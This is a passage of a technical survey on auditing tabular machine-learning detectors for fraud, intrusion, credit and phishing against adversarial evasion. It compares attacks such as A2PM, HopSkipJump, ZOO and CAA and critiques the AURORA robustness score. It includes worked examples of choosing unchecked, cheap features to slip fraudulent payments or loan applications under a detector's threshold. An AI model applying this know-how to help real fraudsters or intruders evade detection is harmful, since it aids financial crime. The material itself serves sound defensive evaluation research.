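Boundary Attack starts from a record that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. The parameters in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* indicate that it alternates sideways steps with steps towards the original, and keeps a step only if the model is still wrong. HopSkipJump also works along the boundary between classes, but it first tests random points nearby to estimate which direction crosses the boundary.

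ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient from pairs of queries. Holistic AI's *ZOO* gives the formula for a direction v and a small step h:

slope ≈ (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h.

This usually gives zero on a decision tree. If the nearest threshold is 1,500 bytes, changing a record's value from 1,200 bytes to 1,199.9 or 1,200.1 leaves its score the same. The attack then has no direction to follow, which is probably why it changed no predictions in this study.

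Vitorino and colleagues designed the A2PM method for tabular data. For each class, it records the range of every numeric field and the combinations of categories that occur in real records. It then shifts numbers by a random fraction of their range, without leaving that range, and replaces combinations of categories with other recorded ones. It repeats this until the model gives the wrong answer or further attempts stop helping.

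The table's figures for accuracy, changed predictions and time come from untargeted runs. The column for malicious records comes from targeted runs on the 737 records that the model had not labelled benign.

| Attack | Treatment of constraints | Accuracy under attack | Predictions changed | Malicious records labelled benign | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | Built in | 11.3% | 89.2% | 84.53% | 0.17 s |
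| HopSkipJump | Repaired afterwards | 57.3% | 42.9% | 48.3% | 196 s |
| Boundary Attack | Repaired afterwards | 90.1% | 9.4% | 12.21% | 422 s |
| ZOO | Repaired afterwards | 99.3% | 0% | None | 2 s |
| HopSkipJump | Ignored | 18.8% | 81.8% | 100% | 193 s |
| Boundary Attack | Ignored | 31.2% | 68.8% | 100% | 420 s |
| ZOO | Ignored | 99.3% | 0% | None | 2 s |

The targeted results matter most in practice because, as *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) points out, an intruder wants malicious traffic to look benign. A2PM made 623 of the 737 malicious records look benign. HopSkipJump without constraints did so for all 737, but almost all of its altered records were invalid, and repairing them cut its success rate by about half. *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025), the dissertation that introduced AURORA, had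 already reported that making altered records valid lowers attack success.

Two of A2PM's three inventors co-wrote the AURORA study, which configured A2PM for this dataset but left the other methods largely at their default settings. This gave A2PM an advantage and makes the comparison between attacks less reliable. It does not weaken the case against the detector, because a misclassified record is evidence against the detector regardless of who designed the attack.

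Boundary Attack shows one of the signs of a weak search. It changed more predictions when it had to reach the benign class (10.9% with repair, 73.7% without) than when any wrong class would do (9.4% and 68.8%). A change to the benign class also counts as a change to a wrong class, so the untargeted runs must have missed some errors. Silva and colleagues note this anomaly. The 90.1% in the table is therefore a poor guide to the detector's robustness. Even A2PM's 11.3% is only an upper limit. An exact verifier for tree ensembles, covered in a later section, might lower it further.

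### Where 13 and 73 come from

AURORA combines three percentages. The attack success rate covers targeted attacks, and the misclassification rate is the share of predictions that change. Attack deterioration is the relative loss of accuracy, which for A2PM is (99.3 − 11.3)/99.3, or 88.62%. The score is

100 − (success rate + misclassification rate + deterioration) / 3.

The tool labels scores up to 20 "not robust", 21 to 40 "weakly robust", 41 to 60 "moderately robust", 61 to 80 "robust" and anything higher "very robust". The worst-case score uses the highest value of each percentage across the attacks. With the attacks adapted to tabular data, all three come from A2PM:

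100 − (84.53 + 89.20 + 88.62) / 3 ≈ 13, "not robust".

With the unconstrained attacks, the same formula gives

100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07) / 3 ≈ 73, "robust".

The 0.14 and 0.12 were originally 100 and 81.8. AURORA reduces both rates when the altered records lie too far from the originals. Changing one category adds 2 to the distance, because two columns change, and changes to the numeric fields add to it on a common scale. The threshold for plausibility is 2 for each categorical field plus the median of each numeric field, which comes to about 4.03 here. If a distance exceeds the threshold T by an amount x larger than T itself, AURORA multiplies the rate by

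T / (20(x − T/2)).

The typical record from unconstrained HopSkipJump had a distance of 147.22. This gives x = 143.19 and a multiplier of about 0.0014, which reduces 81.8% to 0.12%.

The score does not discount deterioration in this way. Silva and colleagues explain that deterioration depends on both clean and attacked accuracy, so a distance penalty would mix the two. But this makes the score of 73 hard to interpret. Without any discounts, the unconstrained attacks would give a score of about 12, and discounting all three percentages would raise it to nearly 100. Because deterioration cannot exceed 100%, a model that misclassified all of these impossible records would still score about 67, which counts as "robust".

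Silva and colleagues say that nobody should read the scores from unconstrained attacks as an absolute evaluation of the model. They include these scores to show how a user could misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable methods. The demonstration works, but discounting invalid successes is part of the problem. Although removing them is reasonable, it leaves almost no evidence about whether the model is robust, and AURORA turns that lack of evidence into a high score. An audit should report such a test as inconclusive.

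### Averages and thresholds

AURORA also computes a standard score from the average over all attacks. The score was 65 ("robust") with the adapted attacks and 83 ("very robust") with the unconstrained ones. So even with suitable attacks, the standard score still rated the detector "robust", although one attack had reduced its accuracy to 11.3%.

ZOO accounts for much of this. Averaging the published results for the adapted attacks gives about 66, close to the reported 65. Without ZOO, the average falls to about 54, or "moderately robust". Keeping ZOO and adding four more methods that failed in the same way would raise the average from 66 to about 83. A developer could therefore improve the score without changing the model, by adding attacks that cannot work on decision trees.

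Silva and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can understate the effect of strong attacks. They offer the standard score as a general picture under typical conditions and recommend the worst-case score for high-risk uses. But an intruder who knows several methods will use the one that works, so it is hard to see how the average helps in judging security. The worst-case score is much better, although it is still based on one attack for each goal. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the attacks record by record instead.

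The plausibility threshold is also a choice. HopSkipJump's repaired records had a typical distance of 4.0, just under that run's threshold of 4.05, so they kept their full weight. If the formula allowed for one changed category instead of two, HopSkipJump's misclassification rate would fall from 42.9% to about 6%, and the average score would rise by about seven points. The worst-case score would barely change, because A2PM's typical distance was only 2.05.

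A single total also lets one kind of change use up the allowance for another. The numeric fields contribute only about 0.03 to the threshold, but if both categories stay the same, those fields can change by the full 4.03 without any discount. In Silva and colleagues' description, the extra penalty for an invalid category also applies only above the threshold, so an impossible record close to the original avoids it. As an alternative to a distance limit, *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) compares an altered record with real records of the class that the model now predicts, so a flow that passes as benign would have to resemble benign traffic.

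### Attacks that follow the rules at every step

Repairing a record after the attack tests an attacker who ignores the rules for a valid record until the end. A more capable attacker would search among valid records from the start. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents a method for this that handles fields the attacker cannot change, limits on values, field types, and relationships between fields.

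The first part, CAPGD, adapts PGD to tabular data. It subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule, repairs certain fields after each step, and adjusts its step size much as Auto-PGD does. An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), lists the penalties. For example, the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts becomes max(0, open − total). A record with seven open accounts and a total of five has a penalty of 2, and a valid record has a penalty of 0.

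The second part, MOEVA, is an evolutionary search. It keeps a population of altered records and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. The combined attack, CAA, runs the fast gradient method first and uses the slower search only on records where that method fails.

Simonetto and colleagues attacked five kinds of neural network on four datasets, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. They attacked only the class that an adversary would want to disguise, such as botnet traffic, and counted invalid results as failed attacks. The table shows some of their results as accuracy under attack. CPGD is an older gradient attack with constraints.

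| Data and model | Clean accuracy | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Phishing links, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Botnet traffic, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

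An evaluator using only the gradient attacks would have found all five botnet detectors perfectly robust. The search then fooled TabNet on every record, and longer searches fooled other models too. The RLN model's accuracy was 94.0% after 100 search iterations, below 40% after 200 and zero after 1,000. The STG model withstood even the longest search. It may really be robust, or the dataset's 360 constraints may make this kind of search ineffective.

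The same doubt applies to a result in *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 models on five datasets. All the malware detectors kept at least 92% accuracy under CAA, even without special training, and the paper calls them completely robust. But it also describes the malware dataset as the hardest to attack, because each record has 24,222 fields and most of them appear in every constraint. Unless CAA is shown to break a weak malware model, the high scores are limited evidence of robustness.

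The benchmark also compared attacks with and without constraints. For models with standard training, resistance to one kind was unrelated to resistance to the other. Adversarial training often helped against constrained attacks. It raised the accuracy of one loan model, TabTransformer, from 7.9% to 70.3% under CAA. But it cut TabNet's clean accuracy on the loans that mattered from 67.4% to zero.

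Simonetto and colleagues conclude that ignoring constraints overestimates robustness, whereas Silva and colleagues warn that it can overestimate vulnerability. Both can happen, depending on how the evaluator counts invalid records. A model looks weaker than it is if they count as successful attacks, and stronger than it is if they count as failures and the attack is bad at producing valid records.

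### Newer results on financial data

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the second error directly by running CAPGD against a neural network that predicts loan defaults and varying only how they enforced the rules. When they discarded invalid records at the end, an average of 3.7 valid records with changed predictions remained. When the attack recalculated the monthly instalment after every step to match the loan's amount, interest rate and term, the average rose to 2,071. When they also barred the attack from changing fields outside the borrower's control, the average reached 2,832.3.

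The attacker probably did better with less freedom because its earlier changes to the forbidden fields had been breaking other rules. With the restriction, every record was valid, compared with about 78% before. On a dataset of online payments, the same kind of restriction had the opposite effect, cutting the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the model relying mostly on fields the attacker could not change.

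Like AURORA's discount, filtering produced a misleadingly good score. Zeng and colleagues measured how well the network ranked bad loans above good ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.308 on clean data and 0.306 after filtering, so the attack appeared to do almost nothing. Against the attack that followed the rules, the network scored 0.105.

The benchmark includes XGBoost, a tree model similar to CatBoost. CAPGD cannot make progress against it, and Zeng and colleagues do not treat those runs as evidence of robustness. AURORA's average would have been better if ZOO had been treated the same way. Under Square Attack, the query-based method in AutoAttack, XGBoost ranked last of three models on the payment data when invalid records were counted, and first when they were filtered out. The study did not test tree models against a black-box attacker who obeyed the rules throughout, so neither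 ranking shows how XGBoost would fare against one.

Other researchers have adopted the constrained attacks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses them on large pre-trained models for tables, and *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports an attack on the loan data that fools a network equally well while breaking the rules less. But few studies treat constraints fully. Of the 53 reviewed in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), only 13 covered fixed fields, valid formats and relationships between fields together. AURORA's repair step does not check relationships either, so it could, for example, pair UDP with a connection state that only TCP can produce. Silva and colleagues list these checks as future work. A2PM avoids such pairings if the user sets it to change the two fields together,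 because it then uses combinations from real traffic.

### From altered records to real traffic

An intruder controls packets, but the detector receives a record that other software computes from them. The connection state, for example, depends on how both machines behave, so an intruder cannot simply choose it. Silva and colleagues altered the records directly, without sending any traffic. Their results show that the detector can lose accuracy when someone replaces its records with similar, valid ones, but not that an intruder could produce all of those records while still carrying out the attack.

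In their 2023 paper, Simonetto and colleagues defend testing at the level of records by citing earlier work. That work found that altering real objects, such as working malware, takes a lot of resources, and that attacks on records can be an effective substitute if they respect the constraints. This is a good reason to start with records, particularly when a test takes 0.17 seconds. The next step would be to try to generate working attack traffic that produces the 623 malicious records A2PM disguised as benign.

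## A fraud detector attacked through selected features

Someone who applies for a loan can overstate their salary but cannot rewrite the bank's record of their past loans. Auditors of a credit or fraud model therefore have to consider which fields an attacker would change, as well as by how much. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) took this approach at Sony in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, using three attacks originally designed for image classifiers. They got every application they altered past their own loan model, and then 6 of 44 altered fraud cases past a commercial system in daily use.

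### The loan model and its threshold

The public part of the study used the German Credit dataset, which holds 1,000 loan applications, 700 accepted and 300 rejected as too risky. Cartella and colleagues treated the rejected ones as frauds. Each application has 20 features, which one-hot encoding expands to 61 numbers. An XGBoost model gives each application a risk score from 0 to 1, and the system rejects those that score above a chosen threshold.

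The score threshold for rejecting an application is rarely 0.5. Genuine records usually far outnumber frauds, so a model trained on such data gives low scores even to many frauds. Before Cartella and colleagues adjusted the threshold, the model caught 38.1% of the risky applications in the validation data. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 raised the share caught to 95.2%, but the share of rejections that were correct fell from 66.6% to 42.6%. On the test data, the model with the lower threshold caught 82 risky applications, or 91%, and the attacks targeted these.

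Attack tools for image classifiers treat the class with the highest probability as the prediction, which for two classes means a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a system flags every payment with a score above 0.08, and a fraudulent payment scores 0.30. The system flags it, but the tool treats it as already accepted and leaves it unchanged. If the payment scores 0.60 instead, the tool stops once the score is just below 0.5, and the system still flags the payment.

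This explains why the results changed so sharply when Cartella and colleagues corrected the threshold. They ran Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, on the flagged applications. All three attacks had a success rate of 0% with the default settings and 100% with the correct threshold. The model was the same in both runs, so an auditor who used only the default settings would have wrongly concluded that it was perfectly robust.

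ZOO also needed a new loss, because its standard loss can reach its minimum while the system would still not accept the payment. For a fraud score p, the standard loss in the simplest case is max(log p − log(1 − p), 0), which is already zero at p = 0.30. The replacement is max(p − τ, 0), where τ is the system's threshold. With τ = 0.08, the new loss is 0.22 at p = 0.30 and reaches zero only when the system would accept the payment.

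### Choosing which features to change

In a feature-targeted audit, the auditor sorts features by whether an attacker can edit them, how much money or effort each change takes, how much the model relies on them, and whether a human reviewer looks at them. The auditor then searches for the combination of changes that gets a record accepted with the least money and effort.

Cartella and colleagues covered everything on this list except cost. They barred the attacks from changing four features: credit history, personal status and sex, other debtors or guarantors, and age. They assumed that reviewers check 10 of the 20 features, including the purpose and amount of the loan. After correcting impossible values, the attacks looked for the smallest change under a weighted distance:

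distance = √((w₁δ₁)² + (w₂δ₂)² + … + (wₘδₘ)²)

Here δ is the change to a feature and w is its weight. If v is the feature's importance to the model, from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants that the auditor chooses, the weight is

- α + βv for a feature that reviewers check
- β(1 − v) for a feature that they ignore.

The weights direct the attack away from fields that reviewers check and towards the unchecked fields that the model relies on most, because changing these is more likely to affect the score. LowProFool, an earlier attack described in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, instead concentrated its changes on features that experts considered less important.

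In an invented example, a thief makes a $600 purchase with a stolen card. The purchase scores 0.30, above the threshold of 0.08. The thief can change the amount, the email domain and the device. An amount of $1,000 counts as 1, and replacing a category counts as a change of 1. The constants are α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Feature | Checked by reviewers | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | 0.8 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 |
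| Email domain | No | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Device | No | 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |

Suppose that cutting the amount to $300 lowers the score to 0.07, while replacing both the email domain and the device lowers it to 0.05. Either change would get the purchase accepted. Without weights, cutting the amount is the smaller change, with a distance of 0.3 compared with √2 ≈ 1.41 for the replacements. With weights, the cut has a distance of 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the replacements have a distance of √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25. The attack therefore replaces the email domain and the device, which reviewers ignore, and keeps the amount the same.

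The formula has a weakness, because a feature's importance makes changing it useful but not easier. An ignored feature with an importance of 1 even gets a weight of zero, so the attack can change it by any amount without penalty.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that the main limit on such attacks should be their cost to the attacker, not how noticeable they are. They give each feature its own cost function and add up the results:

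c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + … + cₘ(xₘ, x′ₘ)

The costs of changing features can be measured in dollars, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. If a thief pays $5 for a new email address and $20 to disguise the device, the two changes together cost $25, whereas reducing the purchase amount means giving up $300 of goods. An auditor can also compare the cost with the gain, since a thief might spend $25 to steal $600 but not to steal $20. Kireev and colleagues found that defences that treat all records as equally valuable can weaken protection against attackers who pursue the most profitable ones.

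### Results on loans and on a working system

Cartella and colleagues added their changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. Where the attacks differ, the table lists figures for Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, in that order. A dash marks figures missing from the study.

| Change to the attacks | Success rate | Impossible values | Checked fields altered | Non-editable fields altered |
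|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | – | – |
| Correct threshold | 100% | 47.6%, 87.0%, 1.6% | – | – |
| Realistic values | 100% | 0% | 592, 554, 159 | – |
| Weighted distance | 100% | 0% | 214, 465, 133 | 63, 159, 37 |
| Editable fields only | 100% | 0% | 228, 418, 153 | 0 |

The attacks had no upper limit on distance, which makes their 100% success rate less impressive. The last row is more informative because the rate stayed at 100% with four features fixed, so changes to the other sixteen could still get every application accepted.

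The attacks needed to alter only a few fields. With the weighted distance, Boundary Attack altered 64% fewer checked fields, a drop from about seven to under three per application if the totals cover all 82 applications. ZOO altered even fewer without the weights, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the weighting. ZOO also did better here than on the tree-based intrusion detector, perhaps because it used a larger step size.

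In one case, ZOO changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, and the risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127, below the threshold of 0.192. In the dataset's coding, this change replaces a balance under 200 Deutschmarks with no checking account.

These results do not show that a reviewer would miss the changes. No reviewer looked at the altered applications, and the list of ten fields a reviewer would check was an assumption.

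To test the commercial system, Cartella and colleagues built a surrogate, a substitute model on which an attacker can practise, and used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions. The real system lowered the risk score of 35 and accepted six automatically, a success rate of 13.6%. Even if the 44 were typical frauds, so few trials give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 27%. Cartella and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training data, and for confidentiality they do not name the altered features. Even so, this test is the study's strongest evidence of a practical threat, because the altered transactions had to fool a model other than the one used to create them.

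The six acceptances also raise doubts about the emphasis on human reviewers. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue that card fraudsters do not need to make their changes imperceptible, because people inspect only a few suspicious transactions. The six frauds never reached a reviewer, so it did not matter how noticeable they were.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) models human review more directly. In its threat model, an analyst inspects the programs that differ most from earlier data, so a malicious program must fool the classifier and stay out of that group. An auditor can compute whether a program meets both conditions without guessing which fields a person will read.

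### Importance scores and one-at-a-time tests

A feature-importance score measures how much a model relies on a feature across a whole dataset, but not whether an attacker can change that feature. An attacker may be unable to change the most important features, as was the case in the payment data used by Zeng and colleagues.

A one-feature sensitivity test changes one feature of a record and keeps the others fixed. This can miss an attack that needs two changes at once. Suppose the detector in the stolen-card example gives these scores:

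| | Original device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Original email domain | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| New email domain | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Changing only the email domain lowers the score by 0.04, and changing only the device lowers it by 0.06. An auditor who added these effects would expect a score of 0.20 after both changes, well above the threshold of 0.08. The actual score is 0.05, because the detector treats a familiar email domain and a familiar device together as strong evidence of a genuine customer.

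Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 30 features with three values each allow about 200 trillion records. Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single change that lowers the fraud score most for its cost. It would find the pair in this example because each change lowers the score a little by itself, but it could miss a pair in which neither change has an effect alone. In their tests on two datasets, the success rate was the same to the nearest percentage point whether the search kept 1, 10 or 100 candidates at each step.

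### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

Another method tries combinations of feature changes in order of total cost, so the first to succeed is the lowest-cost one. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to websites described by 30 features, each rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Moving a feature one step towards "legitimate" costs 1 unit for surface features such as where the page's links lead, 3 for features such as the length of the domain registration, and 4 for slow-changing features such as the domain's age. One unit is roughly what an attacker can do in a day.

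They tested four models on 300 phishing sites that all four had detected. The models' accuracy on ordinary data ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median minimum cost of evasion was 2 for all four. For each model, three features accounted for over 80% of the edits. For one, a gradient-boosted tree model, these features were the page's links, its security certificate and how it handled forms.

Removing weak features helped only when attackers had no low-cost way left to evade detection. A set of eight features that emphasised infrastructure still had a median cost of 2 because it included the site's certificate, which an attacker can obtain free within a day. When Allagan and colleagues also ruled out making infrastructure features look fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of sites could no longer evade the three tree-based models, but all sites could still evade logistic regression.

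Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features, not model complexity, governs robustness. Their results support this for four models with standard training. But they prove only that if a certain share of sites can evade a model through one change at the lowest cost, then at least that share can evade it at that cost. That share still depends on the model. In the benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, the loan models with standard training had similar clean accuracies, but their accuracy under the same attack ranged from 0% to 53.6%.

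A model's design can also stop attackers from evading detection through easy changes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that anyone can add useless sections to a malicious program, whereas removing some parts requires the source code. If a detector's score can only rise as its features increase, and an attacker can only increase them, padding the program cannot make it look harmless. This protection depends on the attacker having no easy way to reduce a feature.

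### Which loan and payment fields are editable

Studies of the same kind of data can disagree about what an attacker controls. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, attacked models trained on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one. It fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88 when their gradient-based attacks could change only fields considered editable. It fell to 0.74 in a preliminary test in which PGD could change any field.

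Zeng and colleagues also used Lending Club loans, but in their study a similar restriction gave the model no protection. The two studies used different models, measures and scales, so their figures are not directly comparable. They also differ in which fields the borrower can change. Zeng and colleagues let the borrower change the loan amount and term but not credit-bureau records. Niewzwaag and colleagues fixed the amount and let the borrower change revolving credit balances. Borrowers choose how much to ask for, so fixing the amount probably makes Niewzwaag and colleagues' attacker weaker than a real one.

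A ranking measure also does not reflect the effect of the threshold. The number of loans on each side of the threshold is more useful to a lender, and Niewzwaag and colleagues report this too. Under attack, their logistic regression model predicted about 7% fewer defaults.

The adversarial training results need more caution. After training on gradient attacks, the neural network scored at least 0.95 on attacked data, although the original network had scored only 0.90 on clean data. An attack should not make applications easier to judge, because an applicant can always submit the original. The attack was designed to make defaulters look like good borrowers, so the network probably learned to recognise the alterations as a sign of default. That would not help against an attacker who altered applications differently, and the protection transferred only weakly to random corruption of the fields.

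An attacker who controls only some of a fraud detector's inputs can still evade it by learning from experience. Lunghi and colleagues simulated card fraudsters who could choose the details of a payment but could neither see nor change the histories of the card and the terminal. The detectors missed about 18% of ordinary frauds. Fraudsters who imitated genuine payments got at most 26% of their attempts past a random forest, a model built from decision trees, and 33% past a neural network. FRAUD-RLA, an attack that adjusts its choices after each accepted or blocked payment, averaged 28% against the random forest and 97% against the neural network over 4,000 attempts. Against the neural network, it averaged 80% over the first 300. An audit using only the imitation attack would have badly underestimated how much the neural network relies on the few fields that fraudsters control.

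### Where the costs come from

Most of these audits rest on assumed costs. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the cost of surface changes, the median cost of evasion doubled to 4, but the same three features remained the main targets. The ranking of weak features may therefore be more reliable than the estimated cost of an attack.

The attack in *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) limits each numeric change to a thirtieth of the feature's range and then tries to alter as few features as possible. It needs no hand-set prices and works on any dataset, but it treats a small change in income and a small change in the age of an account as equally difficult. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on each price, since a system that is robust at those prices is also robust if the real prices are higher. An estimate that is too high can make an audit miss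 an affordable attack.

The cost of manipulating a feature can also be measured. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded their phone use. They paid participants to change particular habits and found that outgoing communications were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and text messages easier than calls. They then offered rewards to people whom a model classified as, for example, high earners. Revealing how the model made its decisions reduced performance by an average of 23% for standard models and about 8% for models that accounted for the measured costs.

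A successful feature-targeted attack is good evidence that a model relies too heavily on fields that are easy to alter. A failed attack is evidence only about the editable fields, the penalties for changing them and the search method that the auditor chose. Neither result shows whether an attacker could make the changes in practice. The Sony model would accept an applicant who claimed to have no checking account, but the study did not test whether a bank would believe the claim.

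## Rare classes hidden by an average score

Suppose an auditor attacks a fraud detector on 990 legitimate payments and 10 fraudulent ones. If the detector still classifies every legitimate payment correctly but misses all 10 frauds, its accuracy under attack is 99%. A program that approved every payment without examining it would score the same. Overall accuracy weights each class's accuracy by its share of the test records, so a class that makes up 1% of the records can lower the score by at most one percentage point.

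Fraud and intrusion data usually have class imbalance, a large difference in how many examples each class has. Breaking the results down by class immediately shows which classes are weak, but finding out whether rarity is the cause takes more work.

### Class results for the intrusion detector

Silva and colleagues published two such breakdowns for the intrusion detector they tested with AURORA. Both cover Boundary Attack with repaired records, one of the weaker attacks in the study. They sort the 1,000 test records by the class that the model had assigned before the attack. Class 0 is benign traffic. (The captions call both runs untargeted, but the totals of the second match the targeted run.)

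| Class before the attack | Records | Prediction changed, untargeted run | Labelled benign, targeted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (benign) | 263 | 14 (5.3%) | Not attacked |
| 1 | 260 | 15 (5.8%) | 33 (12.7%) |
| 2 | 428 | 50 (11.7%) | 49 (11.4%) |
| 3 | 49 | 15 (30.6%) | 8 (16.3%) |
| All | 1,000 | 94 (9.4%) | 90 of 737 (12.2%) |

The untargeted attack changed 9.4% of predictions overall, but 31% in class 3, the rarest class, and 5% in class 0. Class 3 has only 49 records, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the 95% confidence intervals are about 20% to 45% for class 3 and 3% to 9% for class 0. On clean data, the detector's accuracy was 99.74%, but its recall, the share of a class's records that it recognises, averaged only 97.08% when every class counted equally, which suggests that it was already weak on a small class.

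These results do not prove that class 3 was fragile because it was rare. The largest class was the second most fragile, so the rates do not simply fall as classes grow. Because only one class was small, an auditor cannot separate the effect of its size from the effect of any other trait peculiar to it, such as a resemblance to benign traffic.

The search also missed more adversarial examples in some classes than in others. The untargeted run made only one class 1 record look benign, while the targeted run did so for 33. A2PM, the strongest attack in the study, changed 892 of the 1,000 predictions, so it must have changed at least 155 of the 263 in class 0, where Boundary Attack changed 14. The gap between classes nearly disappeared in the targeted run, which made 16% of class 3 records look benign, compared with 12% of records in the other two malicious classes combined. With only 49 records,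 that difference could be due to chance.

### How rarity can weaken a class

Training usually minimises the average loss over all examples. With 990 legitimate payments and 10 frauds, a change that lowers the loss by 0.02 on each legitimate payment and raises it by 1 on each fraud still reduces the total loss by 9.8 (19.8 minus 10). A rare class also has few examples near its boundary, so the model may assign whole regions where frauds could occur to the common class. Adversarial training does not correct this, because it protects only the areas around the training examples.

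A simple invented case shows how adversarial training can widen the gap. A detector gives each payment a suspicion score. The scores of legitimate payments follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of frauds a bell curve centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, so neither class is harder than the other. An attacker can move any score by up to 1. The developer chooses the threshold that produces the fewest errors on the training data. With equal classes, that is the midpoint, 2. If 99% of the payments are legitimate, it is

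2 + ln(99)/4 ≈ 3.15,

because a payment has to look far more suspicious before fraud becomes the likelier explanation.

Adversarial training minimises the errors that remain after the attack, which moves the centre of the legitimate payments to 1 and that of the frauds to 3. The centres are now 2 apart instead of 4, and the best threshold rises to

2 + ln(99)/2 ≈ 4.30.

The table shows the results on payments of which 99% are legitimate.

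| Training | Threshold | Frauds caught, no attack | Frauds caught under attack | Overall accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 2.00 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 99% legitimate, standard | 3.15 | 80.3% | 44.1% | 97.9% |
| 99% legitimate, adversarial | 4.30 | 38.3% | 9.7% | 99.0% |

Adversarial training raised overall accuracy under attack, as intended, but left fraud detection almost unprotected. The attack makes the scores less informative, so the model relies more on how common each class is. Lower decision thresholds, like the one Cartella and colleagues used, counteract this shift.

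### Class gaps in balanced data

Adversarial training can also produce large gaps between classes when every class has the same number of examples. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network with and without adversarial training on the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, then attacked both versions with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The standard network misclassified every attacked image. The table gives error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

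| Class | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | about 7% | 15.5% | 56.4% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy most on the hard classes and also protected them least. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple model with two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. The best linear classifier already makes more errors on the spread-out class. Training against attacks brings the centres of the two classes closer together, which shifts the boundary further into the spread-out class. The same mechanism operates in the fraud example, except that the disadvantaged class there is rare rather than spread out.

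*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, a 2020 study of class-wise accuracy, found similar gaps across many datasets, network designs and training settings, and attributed them partly to classes that share features. Newer models show the same pattern. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench class by class, and cats came last in 13 of them. Their score estimates how large an ℓ2 change each class can withstand, based on how far the model's confidence in the correct class exceeds its confidence in the runner-up. They call the score certified, but sharpening a model's confidence can raise the score without moving the boundary between classes, so it is safer to use for comparison than as a guarantee.

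Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. That is true of the absolute gap, but more robust models have less inequality on the paper's own relative measure. It is between 0.10 and 0.15 for the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores, and about 0.19 to 0.33 for the five with the lowest. The high-scoring models also have much better worst-class scores, so their higher averages do not come from doing worse on the weakest class.

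### Long-tailed training data

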